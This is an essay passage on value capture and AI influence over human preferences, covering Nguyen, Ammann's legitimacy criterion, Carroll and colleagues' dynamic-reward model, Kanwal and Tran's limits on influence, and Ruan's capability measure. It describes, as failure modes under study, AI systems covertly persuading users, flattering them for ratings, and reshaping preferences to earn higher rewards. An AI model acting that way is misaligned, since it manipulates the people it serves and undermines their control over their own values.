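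Value capture in Nguyen's sense has three parts. A person has values that are rich, subtle or still forming. Their surroundings, often an institution, present an explicit and usually simplified version of those values. That version, unaltered, then comes to dominate their reasoning in that part of life. Nguyen sums up this last part as "the simplified version takes over" in an interview quoted in Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy* (2026). Nguyen's book on the subject, *The Score*, was published in January 2026.

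This definition applies whether or not people consent. People buy Fitbits because they hope the numbers will motivate them, and often the numbers do. Nguyen objects that the adopted value fits the person badly. Drawing on the philosopher Elijah Millgram, Nguyen argues that people improve their goals by living with them and noticing whether they are absorbed or bored. Nguyen took up rock climbing and was miserable trying to advance through the official grades of difficulty, but came to enjoy it by looking for elegant climbs and doing them with control.

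Nobody can adjust an institution's metric in this way, because it has to mean the same thing everywhere. People in England once measured land in hides. A hide was as much land as a family needed to live on, so it was smaller in a fertile valley than on poor soil, and only local people could say how large it should be. An acre is the same size everywhere, so a distant official can keep records in acres, but those records don't show whether the land can support a family. Someone who adopts an official metric as a personal value loses the same kind of detail.

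Nguyen's clearest case is the ranking of American law schools by *US News & World Report*. The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder found that before the rankings, students had to think about what kind of lawyer they wanted to be, because schools had different missions. Afterwards, most applicants tried to get into the highest-ranked school. Some were adapting strategically, because employers look at the rankings, but most seemed to care about the rank itself.

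A milder form, which Nguyen calls application capture, would be easy to miss in a survey. Suppose our translator still sincerely says she cares about good translation, but now judges translations by the score the agency's software gives them. Her answers on the Schwartz questionnaire wouldn't change. To detect the capture, researchers would have to show her pairs of translations in which the worse one has the higher score and see which she prefers.

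Someone who aims for high scores but checks every few months whether doing so improves her work is using the score as a tool, and Nguyen has no objection to that. The same goes for the applicants who described themselves as more analytical to an AI assessor, unless they also came to judge themselves by the traits they thought it scored highly.

Nguyen accepts that a shared, rigid target is sometimes worth its drawbacks, as with vaccination rates or carbon emissions, where millions of people have to coordinate. An AI companion that tailors its suggestions to one person is a harder case for the theory. It might detect when she is bored, suggest a slightly different goal, and keep adjusting it until she is absorbed again. These goals would fit her well, so poor fit could not explain why we would still want to object if the company had trained the companion to keep her subscribed.

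### Being able to change course

The objection to the companion is that someone else is directing how the person's preferences change. Nora Ammann, an AI safety researcher, proposes that a change in values is legitimate to the extent that people take an active part in it and can notice, question and redirect it as it happens. It is illegitimate to the extent that something outside them weakens their ability to do so.

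Ammann draws on the philosopher Agnes Callard's work on aspiration. A student who signs up for a course in classical music may not enjoy it yet, but she suspects there is something in it to enjoy, and she works towards hearing it. She can argue with the teacher or give up. If she loves the music a year later, she has changed a lot, but nobody has manipulated her. Someone whose video feed gradually narrows to angry videos about a single subject may change just as much, but without trying to or seeing what the feed left out.

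The criterion also explains what was wrong with the chatbot that slipped arguments about basic income into everyday conversations. Its users couldn't question an attempt at persuasion that they didn't know about. The harm can't have been the size of the change, because the chatbot hardly changed anyone's opinion.

Children are a problem for this view. A four-year-old can't redirect an upbringing, yet parents who teach a child to be kind surely do nothing illegitimate. Adults also undergo sudden changes that they don't steer, such as falling in love with a newborn, and few regret it. Conversely, a change can pass the test and still be a disaster, as when an intelligent recruit studies eagerly to become a fanatic, questioning each step and choosing to go on. Ammann's criterion is therefore better for judging whether someone has wronged a person by changing them than for judging whether the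 person's new values are good.

It may also be hard to apply to AI. A translator who asks a chatbot for objections to its own advice seems to be questioning the process, but the same system supplies the objections. She might need a friend or a rival system to find out what it omitted.

### A model in which preferences can change

These disagreements have a practical side, because engineers have to tell an AI system what to aim for. They usually represent what a person wants by a reward function, a rule that gives a number to each thing the system might do, and they usually assume that the function stays fixed. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop that assumption. Their model, a dynamic reward Markov decision process, has five parts:

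*M* = ⟨*S*, Θ, *A*, *T*, *R*_θ⟩

*S* is the set of possible situations in the world, and *A* is the set of actions open to the AI. Θ is the set of the person's possible states of mind, and each state of mind θ includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions. *T* gives the probability of the next situation and state of mind, given the current ones and the AI's action. *R*_θ is the rating that someone in state of mind θ would give each step.

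An action can thus change the person's state of mind, θ, as well as the world. An AI system that optimizes for high ratings can get them by doing better work or by changing the person who gives them. Carroll and colleagues call a case normatively ambiguous if no single plan is best according to every state of mind the person could reach.

The translator's case is ambiguous in this sense. Each year an AI system either leaves her to practise her craft or takes over the work. As before, she rates practising at 10 and delegating at 4. After her first year of delegating, she permanently rates practising at 3 and delegating at 12. We could score each year by her initial ratings, her final ratings, or the ratings she holds that year. The table gives the totals for practising every year and for delegating every year, over three and five years.

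| Whose ratings count | Practise, 3 years | Delegate, 3 years | Practise, 5 years | Delegate, 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her initial self's | 30 | 12 | 50 | 20 |
| Her final self's | 30 | 36 | 50 | 60 |
| Each year's self's | 30 | 28 | 50 | 52 |

By her initial preferences, practising always wins. By her final preferences, delegating always wins, even over a single year, because the self it produces gives that year a 12. By her preferences from moment to moment, the answer depends on how far ahead the system plans. Delegating earns 4 in the first year and 12 in each later year, so over *H* years it beats practising when

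4 + 12(*H* − 1) > 10*H*

This holds when *H* is greater than 4. At exactly four years the two plans tie, because her original self then rates one delegated year in four, the same 25% weight at which Pettigrew's average tied.

Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Suppose that a change is irreversible, and that the new self would on average give higher ratings than the old self ever could. A system that maximises moment-to-moment ratings will then bring the change about if it plans far enough ahead, even if nobody intends it. In one of their examples, Bob at first hates conspiracy videos and later loves them, and by the third video the system has gained more in ratings than it lost by annoying him.

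The result of relying on initial preferences depends on when somebody measures them, so this option is less safe than it looks. If a company first surveyed the translator after she had delegated for a year, it would record ratings of 3 and 12 and train its system to preserve them. Serving initial preferences can also lead people into a life they will dislike. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that served his original ambition would persuade him to become a poet and then to remain one.

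Carroll and colleagues roughly match these objectives to existing systems. A recommender that learns from clicks is close to maximising ratings from moment to moment. A chatbot that learns from people's judgements of finished answers is closer to maximising final ratings. This may help to explain why chatbots flatter users, since putting people in a good mood is one way to get a better rating.

They also examine five other objectives. For the translator, assume that she would have gone on practising if the AI had done nothing.

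- Natural shifts: the system uses the preferences she would have developed without it. It lets her practise.
- Constrained real-time reward: it maximises her ratings from moment to moment, but must not alter how her preferences would have developed. It lets her practise.
- Myopic reward: it looks only one step ahead. It lets her practise, because 10 is more than 4 today.
- Privileged reward: somebody chooses one set of preferences as the correct one. The result depends on that choice.
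- ParetoUD: it may act only if every possible self rates the outcome at least as highly as if it had done nothing. It lets her practise, because a single year of delegating would cost her original self 6 points.

The objectives on this list may please those who think she should keep practising, but they do badly in other cases. A system that isn't allowed to improve on how people would have developed without it can't be much use as a tutor or therapist. A system that looks one step ahead will still offer clickbait, which people enjoy now and resent later. ParetoUD protects every self, but in many situations it forbids the system from doing anything. Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either risk unwanted influence or are too cautious to be practical.

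The examples are deliberately simple, and in them the system is given every possible self's ratings of everything. A real system would have to estimate these ratings. But this simplification makes the conclusion stronger, because the difficulty remains even with complete information about what each self wants.

The same ratings could also describe a change that almost everyone would hope the system brings about. In place of practising a craft and delegating, the table could list gambling and evenings at home with one's children. A man at first rates gambling at 10 and the evenings at 4. After a while at home, he rates them at 3 and 12. Carroll and colleagues make the same point by retelling their conspiracy example with a different story. So a formula that takes only the ratings as its input can't be right about both the translator and the gambler, unless the two changes are equally good.

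### Limits on how far AI may change people

Kanwal and Tran build on this model in *Constructive Alignment*. They think that AI systems will influence people's preferences whatever anyone does, and that the task is to govern this influence. A system should try to increase a person's well-being over time, but only within limits on how it may change them. They propose five:

- Inner coherence: it should not set a person's momentary wants, practical goals, identity and values against each other.
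- Reflective endorsement: the person, looking back at the end, should not much regret the course that things took.
- Bounded influence: it should not move preferences too far or too fast from where they would otherwise have been.
- Epistemic integrity: it should not increase the factual errors on which preferences rest.
- Empowerment under uncertainty: the less sure it is of what someone wants, the more it should keep their options open.

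The last two would help our translator most. If she delegates because she overestimates how good the drafts are, a system that respected epistemic integrity would not encourage her mistake. And when it is unclear whether she will want her craft back, the system could suggest that she translate something unaided every week. That would take an hour or two and keep it possible for her to return to the life her younger self had. The practice matters because a preference is much easier to reverse than the loss of the skill it depends on.

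Reflective endorsement has the weakness that Harman's examples exposed. It relies on the judgment of the final self, who in our example gives delegating a 12. Inner coherence can also favour the wrong preference. Friedman's obedient wife is in conflict because part of her doesn't want to wash the dishes, and she would become more coherent if that part disappeared.

Bounded influence is the limit meant to prevent such things. Let Δ(*t*) be the distance at time *t* between the preferences a person is expected to have with the AI and those she would have under some baseline, such as life without it. The system must then satisfy

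Δ(0) + Δ(1) + ... + Δ(*T*) ≤ *B*

*B* is the limit on total influence. A second limit, on Δ(*t*) at each moment, is meant to control the speed of change, but as Kanwal and Tran write it, it controls the size of the gap.

Even a small and welcome change in preferences would eventually exceed any fixed budget if it lasted. The translator's rating of practising drops from 10 to 3 after her first year of delegating. Counting that rating alone, the gap is 7 points in each of the next four years, so she has used up 28 points of the budget by the end of the fifth year. A pupil whose AI tutor makes her like mathematics one point more for the rest of her life also uses up 28 points after 28 years.

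Kanwal and Tran answer that the baseline can vary. In education, the right comparison may be with a human tutor, who would also have made the pupil like mathematics, so the gap would be close to zero. But then whoever chooses the baseline largely decides which changes are allowed. If the translator's baseline were a colleague who delegates everything, her own change would not count as influence.

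They write that a baseline without AI suits cases where the main danger is manipulation, but that it would protect an addiction or a prejudice the person already had. They describe their five limits as one possible set. Their framework is useful because it makes visible the decision about which changes count as improvements, but they acknowledge that someone still has to make that decision.

### Measuring welfare when choices can't be trusted

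Economists face a similar problem when they measure whether people are better off. They commonly rely on revealed preference, which treats people as better off when they get more of what they choose. This is reasonable if tastes are fixed, as Stigler and Becker assumed. In *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, Ruan (2026) argues that this approach fails when AI systems respond to people's choices while also recommending, persuading and rearranging options. A system may then become very good at satisfying wants that it helped to create.

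The measure could go badly wrong. Suppose the translator would once have paid 100 yuan for a day at her craft and 40 for a day of delegating, but after a year with AI she would pay 30 and 120. She has switched from the craft to delegating, and what she would pay for her chosen day has risen by 20 yuan. Yet the switch is a loss of 60 yuan by her old valuations and a gain of 90 by her new ones. An economist who saw only her purchases would record an improvement and could not tell how much of it came from better translations and how much from a change in her preferences.

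Ruan proposes to measure what people are able to do and be, and defines an AI system's value as what it adds to their lasting capabilities to live well, compared with a world without it. Prices and profits remain useful signals but do not define value. The measure also depends on who benefits and whether people keep control of their lives. Ruan sets minimum levels in the most important areas, and gains elsewhere can't compensate for falling below them.

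Measuring capabilities avoids the fox's mistake. As *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains, people who adapt may report higher well-being than their circumstances warrant. A capability measure would instead be based on whether the translator could still translate if she wanted to, refuse a job without losing her income, and get an honest opinion of her work. If she could do all of this and still preferred to delegate, there would be much less reason to worry about her. By the same measure, the gambler's change would be a gain if it left him with more money, better relationships and more control over his evenings.

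Deciding which capabilities count is difficult. Translating a novel unaided may be part of a good life, or it may matter as little as doing long division by hand. Ruan wants a legitimate procedure to settle such questions and to set the minimum levels and the baseline, and deliberately offers no formula because one could hide these choices. That is honest, but the theory can't yet tell us whether the translator has lost anything.

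All of these proposals require someone to judge which changes are acceptable. AI companies are badly placed to do it because they earn money when customers depend on them. A government could impose an official idea of the good life on people who don't share it. For most purposes, it is probably right to let each person decide, but that brings back the question of whether to go by the person's preferences before the change or after it.

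Carroll and colleagues give the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that request and order a burger. If it obeys, her earlier request had no effect, and if it refuses, she is bound by the wishes of a person she may no longer be. A friend would probably remind her of her earlier request, perhaps ask her to wait a day, and then let her have the burger. Carroll and colleagues find it somewhat reassuring that people help each other this way without any theory of changing selves. An assistant could do the same for a translator who had asked it at 30 to keep her in practice, as long as its maker accepted losing some of her business.
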